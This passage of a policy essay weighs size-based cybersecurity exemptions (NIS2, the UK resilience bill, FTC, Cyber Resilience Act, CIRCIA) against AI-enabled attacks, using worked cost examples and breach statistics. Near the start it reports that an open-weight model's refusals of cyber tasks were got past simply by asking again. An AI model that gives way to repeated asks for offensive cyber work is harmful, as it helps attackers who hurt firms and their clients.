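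Murphy and Stone's argument assumes that criminals can get capable AI without effective safeguards. One way is to use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that asking again got past the refusals. The developer of a closed model can ban a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

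AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If that delay also held for Mythos Preview, criminals could have downloaded an equally capable model between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of spring 2026.

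### Whether defenders benefit as much

Defenders can use AI too. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered how AI might change nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He concluded that no single answer covers them all. Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more in the short term, but the balance may shift later if defenders coordinate well.

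Murphy and Stone accept that defenders may gain in the end, but they think this applies to firms that invest. They draw on Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found in 2019 that extra effort on both sides helps attackers when overall effort is low and defenders when it is high. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have not found and fixed.

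| Share of flaws attackers find | Share defenders find and fix | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

If AI makes both sides better at searching, defenders suffer at first and then recover. The last row shows a firm that keeps its old habits while attackers improve, and that firm never recovers.

Murphy and Stone give several reasons why slow firms would benefit late. AI can write fixes faster, but software makers already fix most flaws in time, and customers are slow to install the fixes. Verizon's data support this. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the most critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. The median organisation also had 50% more critical flaws to fix. AI is likely to add to that load, because it finds flaws faster than people do.

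AI can also list a firm's computers and software, which might have found the system that Equifax missed, or watch its network for intruders. But every firm's systems differ, so someone has to adapt these tools and pay to keep them running. Murphy and Stone warn against waiting for an attack before investing, because security experts are already scarce and a wave of attacks would send many firms looking for them at once. Repairs to old, tangled systems could then take years.

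AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents advice, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on using AI for work such as making systems harder to attack. AISI also used several leading models over two weeks to search a test copy of its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. The exercise shows that AI can help defenders now, but it took AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams, and the payroll firm has no such teams. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large teams of defenders or the most talented ones.

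The reply about slow firms is weaker for some small firms than for Equifax. Equifax was slow because it was large and complicated, with responsibility split between two executives and old systems that staff had lost track of. A 12-person firm that rents all its software online has little to update, because its suppliers install the fixes. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that slow firms benefit indirectly when their suppliers improve their security, and a small firm that buys everything ready-made benefits most.

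A small firm in that position depends on its suppliers' security, and some of those suppliers are also small and exempt. If the 40-person IT company uses AI to find and close gaps quickly, all 150 of its clients are safer without having to hire anyone. If it is slow, attackers who get in can reach 150 organisations with one attack. In the economic model, the payoff from attacking the IT company is then closer to the combined value of its clients than to the value of a typical firm with 40 staff and €6 million in turnover.

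## The case for keeping or widening the exemptions

Someone can accept that AI makes the payroll firm and the 40-person IT company worth attacking and still want both to stay exempt. Such firms need better security, but it doesn't follow that the law should require them to buy it. Many officials and business groups think smaller firms are already regulated too heavily, and some want to extend the lighter rules to firms with hundreds of staff.

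### Who wants lighter rules

Much of the European case comes from *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024), a report that the European Commission requested from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi argued that EU regulation puts a proportionally higher burden on SMEs and small mid-caps than on larger companies. He proposed cutting reporting duties by 25% for all firms and by up to 50% for SMEs, and giving small mid-caps the relief that SMEs already have.

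Draghi also wrote that the EU has no framework for assessing these costs. About 80% of the items in the Commission's work programmes were relevant to SMEs, but only about half of its impact assessments focused substantially on them. So he could say that the costs weigh more heavily on small firms, as the theory of fixed costs predicts, but not by how much.

For its NIS2 proposal, the Commission cited its targets of cutting administrative costs by 25% for all firms and 35% for SMEs. Eunews (2026) quotes the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, as saying that meeting these targets means cutting recurring costs by €37.5 billion a year by 2029. That averages about €1,400 a year for each of the EU's roughly 26 million firms, although the savings would not be spread evenly. By the end of July 2026, the Commission had counted more than €22 billion of yearly savings, including savings from proposals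 that had not yet become law.

The targets cover only what firms spend on administration. Cutting a reporting requirement that prevents €10 million of damage therefore counts as much toward them as cutting a useless one that costs firms the same to meet.

In the United States, the SEC's chairman wants lighter rules so that more companies will list their shares. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, Atkins (2026) said the filer-status proposal would make public status "more attractive". The proposal would raise the share of public companies with some lighter terms from about 52% to 81%. He argued that when companies list earlier, ordinary savers can share in their growth, not only people with access to private markets. In a speech reported in Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Chair Atkins Argues to Reform Company Disclosure Requirements*,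 he said duties "must scale with a company's size and maturity".

Business associations mostly support keeping or widening the exemptions. Eurochambres' *Position on the Cybersecurity Package* (2026), written for chambers of commerce whose members are over 93% SMEs, welcomes the exemptions in the Commission's NIS2 proposal. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, supports the higher threshold for small mid-caps, although its members might sell more if more firms had strict duties. *Statement from Mike Sax, Founder of ACT* (2024) praises Draghi for recognising the difficulties of small firms. The American small banks' association went further and joined the call to repeal the SEC's cyber rules.

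Small firms do not necessarily gain when larger ones get relief. A firm with 12 staff loses part of its advantage if a competitor with 700 gets the same terms. In *Small midcaps to be clearly defined* (2025), SMEunited insisted that the new small midcap category must not harm SMEs, particularly microenterprises.

### The argument as a whole

These groups give different reasons, and none of them sets out a complete argument. Put together in its most persuasive form, it runs as follows:

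1. Many rules exist to protect society or investors, not to protect each firm from its own misfortune.
2. The harm that a firm can do to others still grows with its size and its role.
3. A firm that cannot meet a duty produces paperwork instead of security.
4. Supervisors responsible for many more firms would watch the critical ones less.
5. Every firm has its own reason to avoid an attack.

If all this is true, a greater threat to small firms is a reason to help them, for example with free advice, simple tools and someone to call after an attack. Making them report to an authority would add to their costs without doing much for anyone else.

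### Whom the rules protect

The first two premises are strongest where harm grows with volume. EU law requires firms that sell batteries to check the supply chains of their raw materials, which costs each firm an estimated €40,000 to €500,000 a year. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) proposed extending the SME exemption to small mid-caps. Companies much larger than these account for the vast majority of the raw materials, so the staff expected the change to have a negligible effect on the law's aims.

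Atkins applied the same reasoning to investors. The companies that would keep the fullest duties account for nearly all the public float, so the market as a whole would lose little information. That does not help someone with most of their savings in one of the other companies, unless that company would otherwise not be listed.

Security is harder to judge by volume, because one attack can hit many small firms. If 500 exempt clinics with 2,000 patients each use the same booking program, a single flaw in it could expose a million patients, more than many hospital groups treat. Supporters of exemptions can reply that the law should regulate the company that makes the program, not 500 clinics that cannot inspect it. That is a good reply, but it requires the law to cover suppliers like the IT company, which NIS2 exempts because of its size.

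Eurochambres acknowledges that size "is not always an adequate proxy for criticality". It is defending firms that have heavy duties even though their failure would do little harm to society. The same reasoning would also extend the rules to a small firm whose failure would do a lot of harm.

### Duties that small firms cannot meet

Some evidence suggests that rules can cost small firms money without making them safer. Eurochambres reports that companies often still need outside legal or technical advice to find out whether and how NIS2 applies to them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *DIGITAL SME launches guide to position SMEs as trusted NIS2 suppliers* describes a survey in which more than half of the SMEs were unclear about what NIS2 required, especially about how to prove to customers that they were trustworthy. Firms that pay for legal advice on these questions have less to spend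 on security measures such as backups.

The other evidence consists mostly of complaints about regulatory burden. BusinessEurope's *Reducing regulatory burden to restore the EU's competitive edge* says that 55% of SMEs call regulatory obstacles and administrative burden their greatest challenge. Paul Rübig, quoted in the EESC's *EU needs fairer and simpler rules to stay competitive*, said that SMEs spend more time on paperwork than on growth. Neither statement shows how much of the burden comes from useless requirements and how much from useful ones that firms dislike.

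The SEC wants to exempt more companies from the expensive requirement that auditors report on their financial controls. As Perry and colleagues note, it acknowledges that these reports improve both the accounts and the managers' own assessment of the controls, but it thinks the savings matter more than what investors would lose.

The burden on a 12-person firm depends largely on what the law requires. The payroll firm could turn on automatic updates, require a second proof of identity at login and test its backups without hiring anyone. If the law instead demanded written policies in ten areas, the firm might buy a set of templates and never use them. The objection about paperwork is therefore a stronger argument for giving small firms short, concrete duties than for exempting them.

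Draghi wanted the EU to let SMEs use AI software to cut the cost of compliance. That would weaken the objection that duties cost too much, but it could also make it even cheaper for a firm to look compliant without being any safer, because software can write a convincing security policy in a minute.

### What more firms would mean for supervisors

The European Commission cites the load on authorities as one reason for moving small mid-caps into the more lightly supervised class. Suppose a national authority is responsible for 800 essential entities and can carry out 400 inspections a year, enough to inspect each entity every two years. If a lower threshold added 3,200 small firms and the authority treated all 4,000 alike, it would inspect a power company only once every ten years, the same as an IT firm with 15 staff.

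But an authority need not treat the new firms like the 800 it already inspects. Under NIS2, most of the new firms would presumably be important entities, which face no routine inspections, so the authority could go on inspecting the 800 as before. If one in 20 of the new firms reported a significant incident each year, the authority would have 160 more reports to read, about three a week.

The objection is stronger for the teams that help firms after an attack. AI lets one criminal attack many firms at once. Without the exemptions, a campaign that hit 300 small firms over a weekend would leave these teams with 300 reports that all called for a quick reply, and a hospital attacked the same weekend might have to wait behind them.

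### What a firm will pay to protect itself

A firm has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would bear itself. The table shows three firms, each with a one-in-ten chance of a breach every year, and the value of a measure that halves that chance. The losses are invented, but the payroll firm's add up to the €360,000 used earlier, now split between the firm and the 5,000 people it pays.

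| | Local shop | Payroll firm | IT company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own loss from a breach | €60,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 |
| Losses to other people and firms | €5,000 | €300,000 | €3 million |
| Yearly value of the measure to the firm | €3,000 | €3,000 | €5,000 |
| Yearly value of the measure to others | €250 | €15,000 | €150,000 |

A legal duty could hardly improve on the shop's own judgement, because the shop would already pay up to €3,000 a year for a measure worth €3,250 in total. The payroll firm would also pay up to €3,000, but for a measure worth €18,000 in total. If the measure cost €8,000, the firm would turn it down, even though its clients' employees would want the firm to buy it.

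The main objection to the exemptions is that a breach harms people who had no say in how much the firm spent on security. Defenders reply that most of those people did have a say, because customers can choose a different supplier, write security into the contract and claim compensation if something goes wrong. This reply holds for a small shop, which may have little more than a list of email addresses and whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

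It works less well for the payroll firm. The firm's clients chose it, but the 5,000 employees whose bank details it holds did not, and few of them could name it.

The reply mostly fails for the IT company. Its 150 clients chose it, but a clinic buys this service because it lacks the skills to judge computer security. A right to compensation wouldn't be worth much either. If an attack cost each client €20,000, the claims would total €3 million, half of the IT company's yearly turnover, and the company would probably go bankrupt before paying them all. It so has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay.

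At the rates used earlier, the full security rule would cost the IT company €72,000 a year and prevent €155,000 of expected harm. At the payroll firm, it would cost more than the harm it would prevent. On these figures, the shop should be exempt and the IT company should not. The payroll firm should also be exempt unless a much cheaper rule is available.

Contracts could close part of the gap left by the exemptions, but the associations that defend the exemptions are wary of contracts too. Eurochambres warns that customers' demands could make compliance mandatory in practice for SMEs. The Commission wants its planned guidelines on suppliers to prevent covered firms from unduly passing their duties on to exempt ones. Both concerns are reasonable when a client sends a 12-person firm a questionnaire designed for a bank. But the more the EU limits what clients may ask for, the less contracts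 can make up for the exemptions.

### Help instead of duties

Eurochambres asks for clearer guidance, standard templates and transition periods that suit smaller firms. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance has published a guide showing small suppliers how to meet the expectations of clients covered by NIS2. Draghi suggested harmonised reporting templates and a single multilingual system for filing reports.

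Help can replace a legal duty when it makes security cheap enough for a firm to want it. If free advice and a ready-made tool cut the cost of the payroll firm's measure from €8,000 to €2,000, the firm would buy it out of self-interest, and 5,000 people would be safer without inspections or paperwork. But if the IT company's measure costs €30,000, help that halved the price would still leave it at three times what the company would willingly pay, even though the measure is worth €150,000 a year to others.

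Help also has to reach firms that are not looking for it. Owners who read a guide are probably more worried about security than those who ignore it, so the firms that most need help may benefit least from guides.

### Whether officials weighed AI-enabled attacks

The Commission came closest to weighing AI-enabled attacks against a higher size threshold. In its NIS2 proposal, it warns of state attackers who use AI, but it cites only the burden on firms and supervisors to justify the small mid-cap category. It does not estimate how much of their savings firms would spend on security. According to Digital Watch, the board that reviews the Commission's impact assessments first gave the proposal's draft assessment a negative opinion, then a positive one with reservations.

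Atkins mentioned neither cyberattacks nor AI in his statement on the filer-status proposal. He had less reason to mention them because the proposal would keep both cyber disclosures.

When the Commission's staff proposed in May 2025 to relax a record-keeping duty in EU data protection law, they did not discuss AI-enabled attacks either. The payroll firm must currently keep a record of how it uses personal data, because it handles such data regularly. Under the proposal, firms with fewer than 750 staff would need a record only where their use of data was likely to pose a high risk to people. The staff assumed this would save a typical SME half an hour a year, worth €14.70, but admitted they had no factual data to support the assumption. They also noted that the records help firms comply with the rest of the law, but did not estimate the value of that benefit. After a break-in, such a record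 would help the payroll firm work out whose bank details the attackers might have taken.

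## The case for criteria other than size

The shop, the payroll firm and the IT company in the last comparison all count as small, but a breach at the shop would cost outsiders €5,000 and one at the IT company would cost them €3 million. Some legislators and researchers would therefore base duties not on size but on what makes a firm dangerous to others, such as its access to other firms' systems or the number of people in its files. NIS2 already covers a few kinds of firm, such as DNS providers, at any size.

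A size rule can also catch the wrong firms. For example, a haulier that carries furniture and building materials, with 300 staff and €45 million in turnover, would be too big to be an SME, even if it held data on only about 1,000 people, mostly current and former staff. If ransomware stopped its lorries, most of its customers could book another haulier within days. An attack could still ruin the firm. The British haulier KNP collapsed after a ransomware attack in 2023, and about 700 people lost their jobs. But most of that damage falls on the firm's owners, lenders and staff, so the owners already have a strong reason to prevent it.

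### Duties by role

Britain's 2018 security rules for essential services cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would add firms that many other organisations depend on. The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The parts described here will then need further regulations before they apply, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*.

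The bill would regulate managed service providers because an attack on one can reach all its clients. The government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) cites a May 2024 incident in which hackers reached the Ministry of Defence's payroll through a provider and put the data of about 270,000 serving and former personnel at risk.

Yet the bill keeps a size threshold for these firms. According to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it leaves out providers with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of up to €10 million, so a British version of the 40-person IT company would be exempt. In a committee debate on 5 February 2026, the opposition's spokesman said there were 11,000 providers in 2023, of which 1,500 to 1,700 were large enough to be covered (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, 2026).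 Osborne Clarke cites a government figure of 12,867 providers, with well over 1,000 in scope. Either way, the bill leaves out most providers, though not necessarily most clients. As another MP pointed out, one large provider could have 80% of a market it shares with nine small ones.

One MP asked whether the government had considered measuring these firms by the data or transactions that pass through them, since headcount means little in IT. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that size is "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk. He pointed to a second route into the rules, which lets regulators designate individual firms of any size as critical suppliers.

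A government policy paper, *Designating critical suppliers*, sets out the conditions a firm must meet to be designated, all of which are required. The firm must supply a regulated organisation directly and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident in those systems must be able to disrupt essential, digital or managed services, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically get the service elsewhere and whether other rules already deal with the risk. The supplier can appeal to a tribunal.

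The government's main example is Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for London hospitals. A cyberattack on the company in June 2024 disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations and contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis put its own losses at £32.7 million.

The IT company could meet these conditions if its passwords would let an attacker shut down the water utility. The payroll firm probably could not meet them. As under NIS2, it does not count as a managed service provider. If it paid the hospital group's 3,000 staff, it would be a direct supplier to a regulated organisation, but a late payday would probably not close any wards. The theft of 5,000 people's bank details would matter little, because the conditions are mainly about services stopping. The furniture haulier supplies no regulated organisation. A haulier that delivered oxygen to hospitals would, but the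 regulator would then consider how quickly the hospitals could replace it.

Critics of the bill mostly accept the idea of judging firms by impact rather than size, but doubt that regulators can apply it. In the debate transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, called it sensible that "the trigger is impact, not size or sector". Her colleague Ben Spencer, a former doctor, argued that the conditions would exclude hardly anyone, because a hospital stops working without its cleaners, porters, taxis or agency doctors, and all the firms that provide them use computers. He wanted numerical thresholds for measures such as economic loss or the number of people affected.

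Spencer also warned that small firms might avoid hospital contracts for fear of designation. If the IT company dropped the water utility for that reason, the utility would have one fewer supplier to choose from, and the other 149 clients would be no safer.

Narayan replied that all the conditions must be met and that he expected very few designations. Regulators would find candidates through the organisations they already supervise, which will have to share their assessments of supplier risks. That seems workable for direct suppliers, but regulators could not easily use it to find a subcontractor two steps away. In its impact assessment, the government could not estimate how many SMEs regulators would designate or what designation would cost them.

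### Duties by data held

The United States has a rule that counts people instead of staff. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, applies its Safeguards Rule to financial firms that are not banks, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. Every firm under the rule must put someone in charge of security, control who can see customer data, encrypt it, train staff and use multi-factor authentication. A firm with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers is spared four further duties:

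- a written risk assessment
- continuous monitoring, or else yearly attack tests and regular scans for flaws
- a written plan for responding to incidents
- a yearly written report to the board

A tax preparer with four staff and 6,000 people in its files must therefore meet all the duties, while a car dealer with 80 staff and 3,000 borrowers has fewer. A firm can stay below a threshold based on the number of people in its files by deleting records it no longer needs, which leaves less to steal, whereas it can stay below a headcount threshold by not hiring, which helps nobody.

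Bradford's formula works when size is measured by the number of people in a firm's files. In the earlier example, a breach at the payroll firm cost other people €300,000, or €60 for each of the 5,000 people it pays. If the yearly chance of a breach is one in ten, a rule that halves it saves €3 per person a year. Such a rule would break even at 5,000 people if its fixed cost were €15,000, and at 20,000 people if it were €60,000.

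The payroll firm would be just over the FTC's line, because it holds data on exactly 5,000 people and the exemption requires fewer than 5,000. The haulier, with data on 1,000, would be well below it. This ranks the two firms by the harm a data theft could do, which is not possible with a headcount threshold. In practice the FTC's rule would probably cover neither firm. The haulier is not a financial firm, and the payroll firm sells its services to businesses, so the employees it pays are not its consumers under the rule. Covering the payroll firm would require a law that used the same measure for every sector.

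A count of people also does not reflect how sensitive their records are. A list of 5,100 email addresses triggers the full duties, while 4,900 complete loan applications do not. The count is also a poor measure of the risk from the IT company, whose own files might contain only a few hundred names and the passwords to 150 clients' systems. Data held is a good measure of the damage from theft but not from disruption, so a law would need to combine it with a criterion based on role.

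### Duties moved to the manufacturer

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to design them securely, sell them with safe settings and normally provide free security updates for at least five years. They must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*), and most of the other duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

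Under the Act, a three-person software company has essentially the same duties as Microsoft. Micro and small manufacturers get some relief but no exemption. For example, they can use simpler documentation and are not fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning. Buyers have no duties as buyers, and those too small to check a product themselves benefit most. Suppose 10,000 firms use a program and each would have to spend €500 to have it tested. That comes to €5 million, mostly for repeating the same work. If the manufacturer tests it once for €60,000, the cost is €6 per customer.

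The cost per customer is much higher for niche products. With 100 customers, the same €60,000 comes to €600 each, and the manufacturer may stop selling the product. So this approach also has a fixed cost, which falls on small manufacturers.

Both test firms would benefit without doing any paperwork. The payroll firm's laptops, router and installed programs would receive updates for years, many of them automatically. So would the haulier's warehouse scanners and office software, while separate vehicle rules cover its lorries. But the manufacturer's duties do not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, and somebody still has to install the updates that are not automatic. Products first sold before December 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, so a haulier with ten-year-old scanners would wait a long time to benefit.

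The laws leave a larger gap for software rented online. The Act covers online services that are part of a product, such as the cloud storage behind a security camera, but generally not a payroll program that runs entirely in a web browser. NIS2 covers many of these browser-based services because it classes them as cloud computing, but only above its size threshold. A 30-person company whose online program handles payroll for half a million people could therefore fall outside both laws, although its customers depend on the company far more than they would if the program ran on their own computers.

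American law relies less on duties of this kind. In *Who Pays?*, an essay for the think tank CSIS, Surnow argues that the government should decide whether software companies are liable for insecure products, as car makers are for unsafe cars. She notes that the software company SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its product. Liability would raise development costs, but it would put pressure on the company that can fix a flaw for everyone.

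### A low floor for every firm

The remaining approach is to require a little of every firm and help those that can't manage it alone. Murphy and Stone propose combining three measures. A statute would define minimum security practices, and a firm that didn't meet them would count as negligent. People could sue a negligent firm that lost their data. Governments would provide security audits to smaller firms or pay part of the cost.

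The defined minimum matters because a firm that meets it owes its victims nothing. Suppose the minimum includes the €8,000 measure that the payroll firm would not buy voluntarily because it saves the firm only €3,000 a year. Without the measure, the firm could also be sued for the €300,000 that a breach costs others, an expected €30,000 a year if every victim recovered everything. Avoiding lawsuits makes up the €5,000 difference if the firm expects to pay at least a sixth of its victims' losses.

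The firm probably would not expect that, because each victim has lost €60 on average, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. California law, which Murphy and Stone give as an example of a right to sue, addresses this by setting a minimum award of about $100 per person without proof of loss. For 5,000 people that is $500,000, which is enough to interest a lawyer but could close a 12-person firm.

Murphy and Stone themselves expect the right to sue to work mainly on larger organisations, which employ lawyers to think about such risks. Smaller firms may not know the risk exists. The haulier, with 300 staff and an insurer asking questions, is more likely to respond than the payroll firm, though a breach at the payroll firm would hurt more outsiders. Murphy and Stone's proposal also covers only the loss of data, so employees left unpaid by an attack that locked the payroll files without copying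 them would have no claim.

Small firms would therefore rely mainly on the audits. An audit identifies problems but does not fix them, and Murphy and Stone add that training more security staff would also be necessary. Surnow suggests that AI companies, or a trusted third party, scan small firms' networks with the strongest models without giving those firms direct access to the models. She worries that small firms will otherwise be left out, because the first 200 or so organisations allowed to use Claude Mythos were mostly multinationals that run critical services.

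People disagree less about what the minimum should contain than about how to enforce it. Garrone (2025), in *Proportionate Cybersecurity for Micro-SMEs*, recommends starting with awareness, multi-factor authentication, updates, backups and a short incident checklist, then adding formal responsibilities as a firm grows more capable. He argues that people abandon complicated routines, so small firms should start with a few simple ones. He developed the model from his work in an EU programme for small businesses and says nobody has yet tested it empirically. Britain's voluntary Cyber Essentials scheme has a similar list of five basic controls. Evidence on security duties is needed to judge whether such a minimum prevents attacks.

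A Texas law rewards small businesses for having security programmes instead of requiring them. Since September 2025, it has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, after a breach if they had a suitable programme in place. What counts as suitable depends on headcount. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need little more than password rules and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need a recognised set of basic controls, and those with 100 to 249 need to follow a full industry framework.

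If both test firms were in Texas, the payroll firm could earn the protection with the lightest programme, despite its 5,000 sets of bank details, and the haulier could not earn it at all. The law sets a minimum standard, but that standard still rests on the assumption that a firm with few staff can do little harm. The reward is also small. Victims can still recover their actual losses, and Texas courts award exemplary damages only for fraud, malice or gross negligence, so a firm that takes security seriously should rarely face them.

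### Size and sector together: CIRCIA

The US Congress had to choose between size and other criteria when it wrote the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act will require organisations in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left CISA to decide which organisations must report.

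CISA's draft rule of April 2024 used both size and other criteria. An organisation in one of 16 critical sectors would have to report if it exceeded the government's size limit for a small business in its industry, or if it met a test specific to its sector, whatever its size. Many of the sector tests are based on what an outage would affect, and would cover, for example, hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. CISA estimated that the rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations, and business groups and some members of Congress objected that this was far too many.

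An American trucking company with $50 million in revenue would have to report, because trucking is in the transport sector and a long-distance trucking company counts as small only up to about $34 million. The payroll firm would not have to report, because it is small and meets none of the sector tests. The draft's size test therefore covers the less dangerous company, while its sector tests fail to cover the more dangerous one.

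Congress gave CISA until October 2025 to finish the rule, but CISA missed that date and moved its target to May 2026. No organisation has to report until a final rule takes effect, and the criteria could change before then. The current text is available in the Federal Register.

### Size is easy to check

The table applies each rule to the two test firms, as though both were in the country concerned.

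| Rule | Payroll firm, 12 staff | Haulier, 300 staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK bill, managed service provider | not covered | not covered |
| UK bill, critical supplier | designation unlikely | designation unlikely |
| FTC's 5,000-person line, if it applied to all sectors | full duties | lighter duties |
| Cyber Resilience Act | safer products, no duties as a buyer | safer products, no duties as a buyer |
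| Texas law | protected with the lightest programme | not eligible |
| CIRCIA draft | need not report | must report |

Of these rules, only the one based on the number of people in a firm's records puts heavier duties on the payroll firm than on the haulier. The others treat the two alike or put heavier duties on the haulier, so dropping employee headcount does not by itself produce a rule that matches duties to risk.

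Defenders of size thresholds have a good practical argument. A headcount is easy to check, but neither an owner nor an inspector can easily say what "significant impact on the economy" means for a firm with 40 staff, and the firm might need a lawyer to find out. One MP in the British debate was surprised that the government's impact assessment valued a contract lawyer's time at £34 an hour, when in his experience the market rate was £300 to £500. Extra criteria also add to the number of regimes. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs who already have to deal with overlapping British and EU rules.

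This argument is strong against open-ended tests like the UK's critical supplier power, but much weaker against numerical criteria, such as the number of hospital beds, people in a database or client organisations whose systems a firm can log in to. The IT company could count its 150 clients from its invoices. Headcount is also less simple when a firm belongs to a group, as Hungary's changes to its NIS2 law showed.

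A regulator could also base a provider's duties on the clients it serves. According to figures given in the British debate, about 9,400 managed service providers are too small for the bill to cover. Each could report once a year how many clients it has and in which sectors, and the regulator could impose the full duties only on those with more than some number of clients, or with a client that runs something like a water supply. If each report took an hour, the total would be about five years of one person's working time. A rule that cost each provider €60,000 a year would cost all of them about €560 million a year.

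Such a register would depend on honest answers from firms that nobody inspects, and a provider could stay under the threshold by splitting its clients between two companies, just as firms can split their staff. Owners who never hear of the form are a harder problem, because a firm that misses an official letter may also be missing security updates. Regulators could find some of these firms by asking the clients they already supervise to name their suppliers, but they would still miss a provider that serves only restaurants and small shops.

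## What breach records show about small and large firms

The worked examples so far assumed that the payroll firm and the IT company each have a one-in-ten chance of a breach in a year. Nobody publishes that chance for firms like these. Several organisations publish figures by size of firm, but depending on what they count, they report that large firms suffer anywhere from about as many attacks per firm as small ones to 50 times as many.

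### Small firms in Verizon's data

Verizon counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 1,000 staff. Verizon recorded 7,152 confirmed breaches at small firms and 466 at large ones between November 2024 and October 2025. About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knew were small.

That definition puts the 12-person payroll firm in the same group as a manufacturer with 900 staff. Verizon's figures therefore can't show whether risk changes at 50 staff, where NIS2 normally starts to apply. Verizon also didn't know the size of 15,006 victims, about two-thirds of the total. If a tenth of those were large, large firms' share of all breaches would be 9% instead of 6%.

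Verizon describes many of the ransomware attacks on small firms as opportunistic. In 38% of cases the criminals had stolen login details, and in 29% the firm had not fixed a known flaw in an edge device, which connects its network to the internet (a firewall, for example). A payroll firm with an outdated firewall would therefore be exposed even if no criminal had set out to target it.

Verizon's data come from almost 100 contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate attacks. This is a convenience sample, made up of the cases Verizon can get rather than a random selection. A breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, a contributor learned of it and the record had enough detail. Verizon warns that very common attacks, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented because so many records of them are available.

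The small-firm records seem to cover an especially narrow range of incidents. About 99% of the incidents at small firms were confirmed breaches, compared with 71% of incidents overall. Outsiders caused practically all the small-firm breaches, while insiders played a part in 12% of breaches in North America and 20% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Staff at small firms probably also email files to the wrong person, but most of these records likely come from sources that track ransomware gangs and their victims, and few from sources that would record a clerical mistake.

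### From shares to rates

As in the earlier example of 990 small firms and 10 large ones, the shares of victims in Verizon's data need correcting for how many firms of each size exist. Suppose that 0.2% of firms have at least 1,000 staff. These firms make up 4% of victims in Verizon's ransomware data, which is 20 times their share of firms (4 / 0.2). Smaller firms make up 96% of victims and 99.8% of firms, a ratio of 0.96. On these figures, a large firm is about 21 times as likely as a small one to appear among the victims (20 / 0.96).

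The ratio depends heavily on the 0.2% share used for large firms. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) quotes a US Small Business Administration estimate that 99.9% of American businesses are small. Using the remaining 0.1% for large firms raises the ratio to about 42. But the agency generally sets the limit for a small business at 500 staff, and its total includes self-employed people with no employees. Raising the limit to 1,000 staff would reduce the share of large firms, while leaving out the self-employed would increase it. If the right share were 0.4%, the ratio would be about 10. The victims in Verizon's data also come from 145 countries, so no American figure fits them exactly.

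Whatever the exact ratio, the 96% is not evidence that criminals prefer small firms, because small firms make up at least 96% of all firms.

The ratio also doesn't show that criminals attack large firms 21 times as often. Large firms have staff who look for intrusions, more often have a legal duty to report them, and can afford the investigators who supply Verizon with data. If contributors heard about half of the breaches at large firms and a twentieth of those at small ones, a true ratio of 2 would appear in the data as 20.

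### Surveys that include firms with nothing to report

A survey of randomly chosen firms avoids part of this problem because it also counts firms that had no breach. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025. According to its technical report, the survey is designed to represent businesses of every size, including the smallest, which many other surveys leave out. Statistics Netherlands' *Fewer cyber incidents among businesses, large enterprises more resilient* gives Dutch figures in similar size bands.

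| Share of firms affected in a year | Under 10 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, any breach or attack, 2025 | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| UK, cyber crime, 2025 | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |
| Netherlands, incident with consequences, 2024 | 3% | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Netherlands, incident with consequences, 2016 | 9% | 18% | 29% | 39% |

Risk rises with firm size in every row, but the increase is much smaller than the ratio of 21. A large British firm is 2.8 times as likely to report a cyber crime as one with fewer than 10 staff, and a large Dutch firm is about five times as likely to report an incident.

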